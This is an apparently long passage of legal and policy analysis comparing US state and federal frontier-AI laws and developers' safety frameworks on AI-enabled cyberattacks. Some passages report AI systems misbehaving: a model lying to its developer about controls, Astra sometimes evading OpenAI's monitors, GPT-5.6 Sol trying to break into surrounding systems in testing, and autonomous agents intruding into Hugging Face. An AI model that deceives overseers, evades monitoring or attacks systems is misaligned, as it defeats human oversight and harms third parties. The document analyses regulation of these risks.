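Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that any state AI law would burden companies too much. None of them seems to have taken a public position on the autonomy condition.

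On 8 September, three days after the amendments, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the bill dealt with the largest things that could go wrong, "things like large-scale cyberattacks", but didn't mention that it covered only autonomous ones. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Nothing in the letter suggests that the company asked for the change to the cyberattack wording.

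After Newsom signed the bill, the advocacy group ARI argued that it would be "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. Its main complaint was that a company could identify a serious catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty to reduce it. ARI also quoted Newsom's assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough". It described the cyber part of the definition as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks" and didn't object to the restriction to autonomous activity, even though it mentioned that several companies had found people using their models for offensive cyberattacks.

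### Why help with weapons counts and help with hacking doesn't

SB 53's weapons provision covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, even if a person does all the physical work and makes every decision. The same level of help with a cyberattack isn't covered if a person does the work and makes the decisions.

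Neither committee analysis gives a reason for treating the two differently. In July the committee wrote that all the listed capabilities would once have required expert-level knowledge, and gave the example that a model can write the code for a virus. The committee repeated the passage almost word for word in September, after hacking assistance had been removed from the bill. The law's opening findings still list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a possible source of catastrophic risk, in a passage that covers both malicious use and malfunction.

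The marginal risk argument is one plausible explanation. A would-be hacker can already download working attack tools, whereas few people can get competent help with a biological weapon. The July wording also set no minimum level of help, so in principle it covered a model that fixed a few lines of an attacker's code, if the fix contributed materially to a disaster. But the drafters could easily have answered that objection by following the weapons limb and writing "expert-level assistance in a cyberattack", which would have excluded routine help and kept the serious cases.

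Another explanation is that hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to release a nerve agent, while cyber defenders need much the same help as attackers. That would be a strong argument against banning the help, but it is weaker against SB 53, which only requires developers to describe, assess and report risks.

The state of the evidence may also have influenced the definition. The governor's report found that evidence had grown since March 2025 for two concerns in particular, loss of control and models helping novices with weapons, and the enacted definition follows that division fairly closely. But the report's quotation from Google shows that evidence about hacking assistance was also available.

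The limit to autonomous attacks was most likely a political compromise, though no public document confirms this. The trade groups wanted the bill to exclude cyber threats, and Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign. The limit kept cyberattacks in the law but removed the part that industry disliked most.

### Which cyber events a developer must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model. The July version of the bill made any unauthorised access to the weights reportable, as well as any loss of control that caused financial damage. The enacted law requires death or bodily injury in both cases.

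| Event | Reportable under the 8 July text | Reportable under the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Yes | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control and destroys $300 million of data, with no injuries | Yes | No, unless the deception category applies |
| A model escapes control and disrupts a hospital, injuring 12 patients | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised model does $1.3 billion of damage in one attack | Yes | Yes |
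| A gang directs every step of an attack, using a model's advice, and does $1.3 billion of damage | Yes | No |

The 12 injured patients count, even though there are fewer than 50, because the loss-of-control category has no minimum number of victims. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could still argue that it never lost control of the model and only gave it bad instructions.

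Deception is the only category that never requires actual harm, but the deception must show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener gives the example of a developer that, during routine testing, catches a model lying about how well its controls are working. A model that broke into outside systems and hid this from its developer's monitors could also qualify, even if it damaged nothing, because it would have shown that it could attack systems and avoid oversight.

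Some summaries make the duty sound broader than it is. Wiener's press release lists "major cyber-attacks" as reportable incidents, without the autonomy condition. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) says that if a model autonomously starts a cyberattack, for example, its developer must notify an authority within 24 hours. Under the statute, the attack must qualify as a critical safety incident, and the 24-hour deadline applies only if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The deadline for other critical safety incidents is 15 days.

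All frontier developers must report, but the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, though the office doesn't have to review them. The Assembly's floor analysis, California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the office's work under the law might cost the state a few million dollars a year.

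The whistleblower chapter has its own, slightly longer list of critical safety incidents, which also includes theft of a model's weights that leads only to property damage or loss. The chapter protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of these incidents, but its longer list doesn't expand what a developer must report. For example, if thieves steal a model and use it to rob a bank of $200 million without hurting anyone, the developer doesn't have to report the model's theft, even though the staff who guard against such thefts have whistleblower protection.

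## New York's amended act, Illinois's SB 315 and the proposals of 2026

Less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53, New York Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act if lawmakers rewrote it to resemble California's law. She had reportedly threatened to either replace the entire text with California's law or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, negotiated a compromise that replaced much of the June text with California's wording but kept several of New York's own provisions.

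Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, lawmakers introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so its definition of critical harm seems to have been formally in force for about a week in March, until the amendment postponed the effective date.

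### New York's definition before and after the deal

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June article and defines "catastrophic risk" in California's words. It adopts the parts of California's definition on cyberattacks, weapons and evading control, along with its single-incident rule and three exclusions.

| Part of the definition | June 2025 text | Amended text |
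|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial threshold | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Autonomy condition | No meaningful human intervention | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Autonomous acts that count | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including soliciting or aiding one | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
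| Model that must act | Any AI model | A frontier model |
| Developer's activities | Use, storage or release | Development, storage, use or deployment |
| Harm by an intervening human | Counts only if three conditions hold | No special rule |

The new definition covers some attacks that the old one missed. In the Assembly debate, Jake Blumencranz described a plane with 87 passengers being brought down. If an unsupervised model hacked the plane and caused the crash, the deaths would now exceed the threshold. The definition also more easily covers a model that breaks out during training and attacks a bank, because the list of activities includes "development". Since the definition names cyberattacks, a court no longer has to match the model's conduct to a particular computer crime and work out what the model intended.

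The amended definition also excludes other attacks. The June text could have covered a bank robbery by a small AI hacking program that a gang had built with a frontier model, because under it any AI model could commit the crime. The amended text requires a frontier model to carry out the attack. An attack may also now fall outside the definition if a gang member watches it without stepping in, because the condition mentions oversight and supervision. The amendment also removed the words about aiding a crime, which were the best basis for arguing that New York covered a model advising a human hacker.

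No public account seems to explain who wanted which part of the definition. When the bill was signed, its sponsors complained in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. That shows pressure on the bill as a whole. New York may simply have adopted the cyberattack wording along with the rest of California's text.

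The statute is the best source for the definition, because summaries vary. Wiley's alert, for example, adds that a model must evade control in a way that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. In the bill, that condition applies only to the deception category of reportable incidents.

### What still differs from California

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York use the same definition of catastrophic risk but different reporting deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe one has.

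The June text already had a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it applied to a wider set of events, including some that only showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's list of incidents, most of which require actual harm. New York will therefore receive reports of fewer events than under the June text, but it will receive them sooner than California will.

The 72-hour deadline may achieve less than it appears to when a cyberattack injures nobody. Early damage estimates are often far too low, so a developer might have no good reason to believe that losses had passed $1 billion until weeks after the attack, and the 72 hours would start only then. But if a model escapes its developer's control and disrupts a hospital, one injured patient is enough to start the 72 hours.

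New York's section 1423 has the same rule on lost equity value as California's law, and in both laws the rule is outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services could matter more for the definition, because it can make rules to implement the act. It can't lower the $1 billion threshold or remove the autonomy condition, since those are in the statute. But it could probably explain what counts as a "single incident" or a "cyberattack", which the act doesn't define. From 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the act, which could include changes to the definition. California requires no such review of its definition.

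New York has begun preparing to enforce the law. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, and the new office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Illinois copies the definition and adds audits

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definition. The engrossed text, the version one chamber passes to the other, has the same thresholds, the same cyberattack clause and autonomy condition, and the same three exclusions. It doesn't define "cyberattack" either. Under a rule in the section on penalties, lost equity value doesn't count.

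Illinois legislators had followed California from the start. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, proposed a public computing resource called ILCompute, a counterpart to California's CalCompute, and would have had a state department recommend updates to the definitions. The definition in the amendment to SB 315 that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May 2026 already had California's opening words and casualty figure (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

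These texts show no sign of bargaining over the cyberattack part of the definition. The drafters seem to have focused on the audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a significant new obligation. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer can forbid the auditor to copy documents and require that they be read on the developer's premises. Judging from the text, those limits look like concessions to companies worried about their secrets.

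The audits don't extend the law to hacking assistance. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, such as writing a framework and assessing catastrophic risks. The cyberattack limb doesn't cover the help a model could give a human hacker, so the auditor has no breach to report if a company's framework never discusses that help.

| Provision | California's SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
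|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Official report that can recommend changing the definition of catastrophe | Not required | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |

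Illinois's act also has an unusually broad clause on compliance through federal law. All three states can let developers report incidents under a federal standard about as strict as their own, but Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois's clause also covers catastrophic risk mitigation and independent audits. A developer that follows a suitable federal law counts as complying with the whole Illinois act. So if Congress passed a comparable law with a somewhat different cyberattack definition, a company could choose to assess its models under the federal one.

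### RAISE Act 2.0 adds powers and leaves the definition alone

In late October 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced S10731, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0. They cited recent incidents, and supporters pointed in particular to the July intrusion by autonomous AI agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes new duties and powers in some detail but no change to the definition of catastrophe.

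The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, even if they have little revenue because they haven't released a product. State-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments. The companies would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk, and would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated. The new state office could limit the computing power the companies use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York.

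These powers would make the existing definition much more important. Its narrow cyberattack limb now affects what a company has to write about and report, but under the new bill it could determine whether the state may restrict the company's computing power. If the definition stays as it is, the office would struggle to justify a limit when tests show that a model makes skilled human hackers ten times faster but can't complete an attack by itself. It would have a much better case against a model that could attack a large company unattended. The duty to report increases in risk might still bring the first model to the state's attention, depending on how the bill defines such an increase.

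An earlier New York bill, which Gounardes introduced in May 2026, takes the same approach. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the office would have to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". That revives some of the substance of the deployment ban in the June 2025 text. The bill also relies on the existing definition.

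### The FRONTIER Act's "cyber weapon"

A federal bill comes closer to restoring hacking assistance. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

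The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's casualty and damage thresholds, single-incident rule and exclusions. It also keeps a provision on autonomous cyberattacks but removes "supervision" from the autonomy condition. The deletion probably changes little, because a person who supervises an attack usually also oversees it.

The federal bill's important change is to the weapons limb, where it adds "cyber weapon" to California's list and covers any assistance in developing or releasing one "that is not publicly available". This limb has no autonomy condition, so it applies even if a person chooses the victim, directs every step and launches the attack.

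The bill's definitions section doesn't define "cyber weapon" or "cyberattack". A program that wipes a company's servers is surely a cyber weapon. An exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, probably is too. But many intrusions need no new software. A criminal can log in with a stolen password and delete a company's data with the company's own administration tools. If a model is used to guide him through this, it has helped with a cyberattack, but it's hard to say that he developed or released a weapon.

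The table shows how four kinds of help would fare if the criminal directed the attack himself and the damage was large enough. The SB 1047 column assumes he attacked critical infrastructure.

| What the model does for the criminal | SB 1047 as passed | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a new program that destroys data | Arguable, since code may not be "instructions" | Not covered | Covered |
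| Finds an unknown flaw, which he then exploits | Doubtful | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Coaches him step by step in using the victim's own tools | Covered | Not covered | Doubtful |
| Gives him an attack program that is already on a public website | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The federal wording handles code better than SB 1047's "precise instructions" did, but it handles coaching less well. It is also narrower than the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which covered any assistance in a cyberattack. Defining a cyber weapon to include a plan or set of commands tailored to a particular victim would close much of the gap on coaching.

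"Not publicly available" causes a different problem, because a released chatbot's help is arguably available to the public. On that reading, the limb would hardly ever apply to a released model. The sponsors can't have meant this. Their own summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, refers to assistance "not otherwise publicly available", which implies a comparison with other sources, but that limb of the bill omits the word "otherwise".

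Even with that word added, a developer could argue that its model's help is publicly available because a rival's chatbot offers the same help. The bill's exclusion for public information does not count information from other foundation models, but the weapons clause has no such restriction. California's privacy committee had noticed a similar flaw in its own draft of SB 1047.

The federal wording also drops California's requirement that help be "expert-level". If a model fixes a simple error in a criminal's unpublished code, nobody else has that exact fix, so the help might count even though any programmer could have provided it. The developer's activities would still have to contribute materially to the disaster, which should exclude trivial corrections. But the trade groups that objected to "assist in a cyberattack" in 2025 could object to this text for much the same reason.

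The bill covers near misses more fully than the state laws do. It counts any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. A developer would probably have to report losing control of a model even if the model only got into a hospital's network and did minor damage there.

The wording would also have more serious consequences than California's. According to the sponsors' summary, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Penalties for violating an order could reach $10 million a day per violation. A court might have to decide for the first time what a cyber weapon is if an order were disputed.

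### Whether Congress would displace the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the federal rules. The effect on a state limit on computing power, like the one in the RAISE Act 2.0, is less clear because such limits aren't on the summary's list of prohibited subjects.

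Congress has considered other versions of this bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. As of 17 September, none of the AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

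### The case for one definition and the case for correcting it

Because the definitions are identical, a developer that offers a model nationwide can make one assessment of catastrophic risk and use it in all three states. Morrison Foerster thinks New York's amendment may make it somewhat easier to comply with several states' laws, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* described New York and California as having "largely converged" on one regulatory framework. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that federal law should prevent a patchwork of state rules.

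But much of this saving would have remained if one state had adopted a broader definition. A developer's framework is public, and a company would probably write it to satisfy the broadest definition and use it everywhere. New York and Illinois were willing to add duties that California lacks, such as a shorter deadline and audits. Adding "expert-level assistance in a cyberattack" to the shared text would have given companies one more risk to assess, and several already test for it. A definition broader than SB 53's in some respects and narrower in others would have caused more trouble. New York's June text was like that, so there was a reasonable case for replacing it.

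New York's sponsors may have had no real chance to improve on California's wording, because the governor was threatening a veto. Illinois legislators had more freedom, as far as the public record shows, but little experience to learn from. SB 53 had been in force for less than five months when Edly-Allen filed her amendment, and the Hugging Face intrusion hadn't happened yet. But comparing the July and September 2025 texts of SB 53 would have shown them that the definition left out hacking assistance.

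Courts in the three states may also interpret the same words differently. They may have to decide what "cyberattack" and "single incident" mean, and each may look to its own state's computer crime law. California courts must read SB 53 liberally, and New York's new office may issue its own rules. If a court in one state decided that a six-week campaign against 80 companies was a single incident, courts elsewhere wouldn't have to agree.

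Because states share the text, its mistakes are also harder to fix. A legislature that changes the definition now will face an objection California's drafters never did, that it is breaking up a common standard. The American Enterprise Institute defends transparency laws partly because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That pace is also a good reason to revisit a definition based on a 2025 judgment about which kinds of AI-assisted hacking deserved attention.

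A federal law could correct the definition for the whole country, but if it also displaced state law, only Congress could correct it again. If a criminal then used a model's coaching to cause a $2 billion blackout without any new software, and "cyber weapon" proved too narrow to cover it, California couldn't add coaching to its transparency law. A three-year limit on preemption, like the one in the June draft, would at least let states change their laws after it expired.

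In a letter of 16 September to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security Project Action, which had both sponsored SB 1047. The groups warned against eliminating "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". For the definition of catastrophe, a federal minimum seems the better choice. Every developer would have to consider the federal list of risks, and a state that added one would mostly just make the assessment longer. The argument for a single national rule is stronger for reporting deadlines and forms, because a company dealing with an attack might otherwise have to send different reports to several governments within days.

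## How developers' safety frameworks apply the definition to cyber capability

SB 53 describes which disasters count as catastrophic but leaves large developers to decide how good at hacking a model must be before it poses a risk of one. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The thresholds can have several tiers.

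The law's cyberattack provision covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's and Google's thresholds also cover hacking assistance, which the legislature took out of the bill in September 2025.

### Four developers' thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two documents, one for regulators and one setting out the company's own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is its framework under SB 53 and is also used for the EU's rules. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has used since December 2023 to rate dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and calls its older Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

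OpenAI's governance framework sorts cyber capability into three tiers. A Tier 1 model gives help equivalent to that available from public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations a substantial boost by removing bottlenecks to scaling their attacks, for example by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and execute a novel attack "given only a high-level desired goal". Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

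The same document repeats SB 53's figures but mistakenly leaves out serious injuries, which the statute counts along with deaths. It refers to more than "50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. An attack on hospitals that seriously injured 70 patients and killed nobody would meet the statute's figure but not OpenAI's. The error may not matter much, because OpenAI gives these figures only as an example of severe harm.

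OpenAI moved the four crimes that share a clause with cyberattacks in SB 53 to a category called "loss of control" and gave cyberattacks their own category. The cyber category concerns "enabling" large attacks, for instance by lowering the barriers for malicious actors, and does not include the autonomy condition.

Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework says the framework covers "cyber offense" and uses tiers, but doesn't quote the tiers or give the statute's figures. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk and put off setting a threshold. Version 3.0 (2026) dropped the category, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that Anthropic has no cyber threshold.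 That is true of the voluntary policy, but the paper overlooks the compliance framework's tiers.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it by providing enough "uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. Uplift means helping someone, so the threshold fits attacks by people using a model better than the attacks by an unsupervised model that SB 53 describes.

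Meta's framework starts from outcomes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists automated attacks on hardened networks, the discovery of unknown flaws at scale, and large-scale fraud as examples of Meta's scenarios. The fraud scenario resembles SB 53's "theft by false pretense" more than a cyberattack.

| Developer and document | Cyber threshold | Help to human attackers | Attacks by the model alone | Critical infrastructure | SB 53's figures |
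|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers | Covered | Covered | "Critical systems", undefined | Repeated, but for deaths only |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | None | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Enough uplift to add severe expected harm | Covered | Not expressly | Not named | Not repeated |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Outcomes in listed scenarios | Probably covered | Covered | Not in the examples | Not in the examples |

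Some developers have no such thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, and Anterola and colleagues cite METR's finding that nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds.

### Many small attacks and poorly defended targets

Company thresholds also differ from the statute in how they treat harm spread over many attacks. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the average harm when it does. They define a model's risk as the amount it adds to that product.

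Suppose criminals attempt 2,000 attacks a year on mid-sized companies, 5% succeed, and each success costs $4 million, for a total of $400 million a year. If a model lets them attempt 4,000 attacks and doubles their success rate to 10%, the total rises to $1.6 billion. Google might well consider the additional $1.2 billion a year severe, and the model has removed a bottleneck to scaling attacks, as OpenAI's Tier 2 requires. SB 53 very likely covers none of this harm, because people direct the attacks and each incident costs only $4 million.

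Anterola and colleagues use SB 53's figures as a benchmark for their own proposed threshold, though they acknowledge that the statute counts a single incident while they count a yearly total. They apply the benchmark to misuse, which they define as an AI system helping a human cause harm. Like OpenAI, they use the statute's numbers without its autonomy condition.

Their method also adjusts for how a company releases a model. Exposure is set at 1 for a public service, is lower for restricted access, and can be higher for a model that anyone can download and modify. The values in their cyber model are illustrative, so the method is more useful for comparing policies than for deciding whether a particular model is safe.

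OpenAI's thresholds may be narrower than SB 53 in one respect. Tier 2 mentions "reasonably hardened targets" and Tier 3 mentions hardened ones, but SB 53 makes no distinction based on how well the victim was defended. A model that could only break into badly maintained systems might still cause a billion dollars of damage if enough hospitals or water companies ran the same old software. Tier 2 could include such a model, since its examples aren't exhaustive, but a company that tests mainly against hardened targets could miss the danger.

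*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that the High level requires "automating" and that models might massively boost human hackers before they automate anything. OpenAI's word "including" again leaves room for other cases, but both of the examples it gives involve automation. It is therefore unclear whether a model that only speeds up a skilled hacker would meet the threshold.

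### GPT-6 Astra: a model rated Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development at that level, whether or not the company plans a release, so OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls.

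On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

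Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a single file, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. OpenAI doesn't define "critical systems", but these tests help show what it means by the phrase. The company counted widely used software, whereas SB 1047's "critical infrastructure" meant things like the electric grid. Flaws in a common browser could affect far more victims than flaws in one utility, so OpenAI's choice is sensible for measuring skill, though it reveals less about how much damage a particular attack would do.

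OpenAI planned its safeguards around two dangers: malicious users attacking others with the model's help, and the model taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. SB 53's autonomy condition fits the second, but it fits the first only if the user leaves the model to run the attack alone.

OpenAI tried to prevent malicious use of Astra by training it to refuse harmful requests, adding automated filters, and limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It plans to give defenders wider access later. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on the other safeguards to catch harmful requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

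To guard against unauthorised actions, the company monitors the model's reasoning and conduct and can stop a task automatically. It also ran tests designed to catch models taking such actions, after its own test agents attacked another company in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September together with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report on its testing. SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments at each release, including the involvement of outside evaluators, and a system card can serve as that summary. The Astra card describes outside testing by the security company Gray Swan. It also discloses that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. On 9 September, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish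 reliability in other settings.

But the card's opening summary, also published separately as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), rates Astra under the Preparedness Framework and mentions neither "catastrophic risk" nor Tier 3. Readers can infer whether Astra reaches Tier 3, because OpenAI defines that tier in nearly the same words as Critical, but the summary doesn't state whether the company considers a billion-dollar attack foreseeable. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the formal assessment goes into a separate "Safety and Security Model Report", which may use the statute's terms.

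### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, seven months before it released Astra, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The release led to the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the company's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full access for automated use and restricted sensitive security work to vetted professionals.

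These measures dealt with misuse by people. The Preparedness Framework also called for safeguards against a High model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, and that SB 53 had made the commitment legally binding.

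OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said these safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had included that reading in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believed the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

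OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy. A model that can hack but can't work alone for long is dangerous mainly when people misuse it, so safeguards against harm it might cause on its own matter less. SB 53 makes a similar distinction. But the legal question is what the framework said when OpenAI released the model, and an exception it didn't contain wouldn't help the company, even if the exception was sensible. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

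The factual claim was also open to challenge. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". Working on a task for hours may not amount to long-range autonomy, but OpenAI's governance framework later described a more cautious practice. When the company couldn't rule out that a model crossed a threshold, it had treated the model as crossing it.

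SB 53's good-faith exception protects honest, reasonable statements about compliance, so OpenAI could probably defend having said that it complied. The exception doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading, the company's good faith might reduce the penalty but wouldn't clearly remove the violation.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would not confirm or deny an investigation. There seems to have been no public finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex, so nobody has settled who decides what an ambiguous framework means.

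### What binds a company that promises more than the law requires

OpenAI's and Google's thresholds clearly cover more kinds of hacking assistance than the statute does, and probably more cases where harm is spread over many attacks. Whether California can hold a company to the parts of its threshold that go beyond the statute depends on how a court reads the company's duty to comply with its own framework.

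SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", even if the law didn't require the commitment it broke. On that wording, OpenAI's commitments about help to human hackers are enforceable. OpenAI's best counterargument is that the statute defines a framework as protocols for managing "catastrophic risks", so a passage about other risks isn't legally part of it. OpenAI could add that it also wrote the document to meet European rules, which is clearly true of some parts, such as the one on manipulating public opinion.

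The first reading seems better, at least for cyber capability. OpenAI calls the whole document its framework under SB 53, and a single tier often covers both kinds of attack. The same skill lets a Tier 2 model automate an attack for a criminal or carry one out unsupervised, so a court would find it hard to enforce the tier for one purpose and ignore it for the other.

It also matters which OpenAI document counts. The Midas Project relied on the Preparedness Framework, which tied particular safeguards to a rating. OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, says the company "tailors" its measures to a model's capability, "as appropriate", and doesn't list safeguards for each cyber tier. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI judges what is acceptable. A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would now be harder to bring.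 OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework goes beyond current legal requirements, which suggests that the company regards the framework's additional promises as voluntary.

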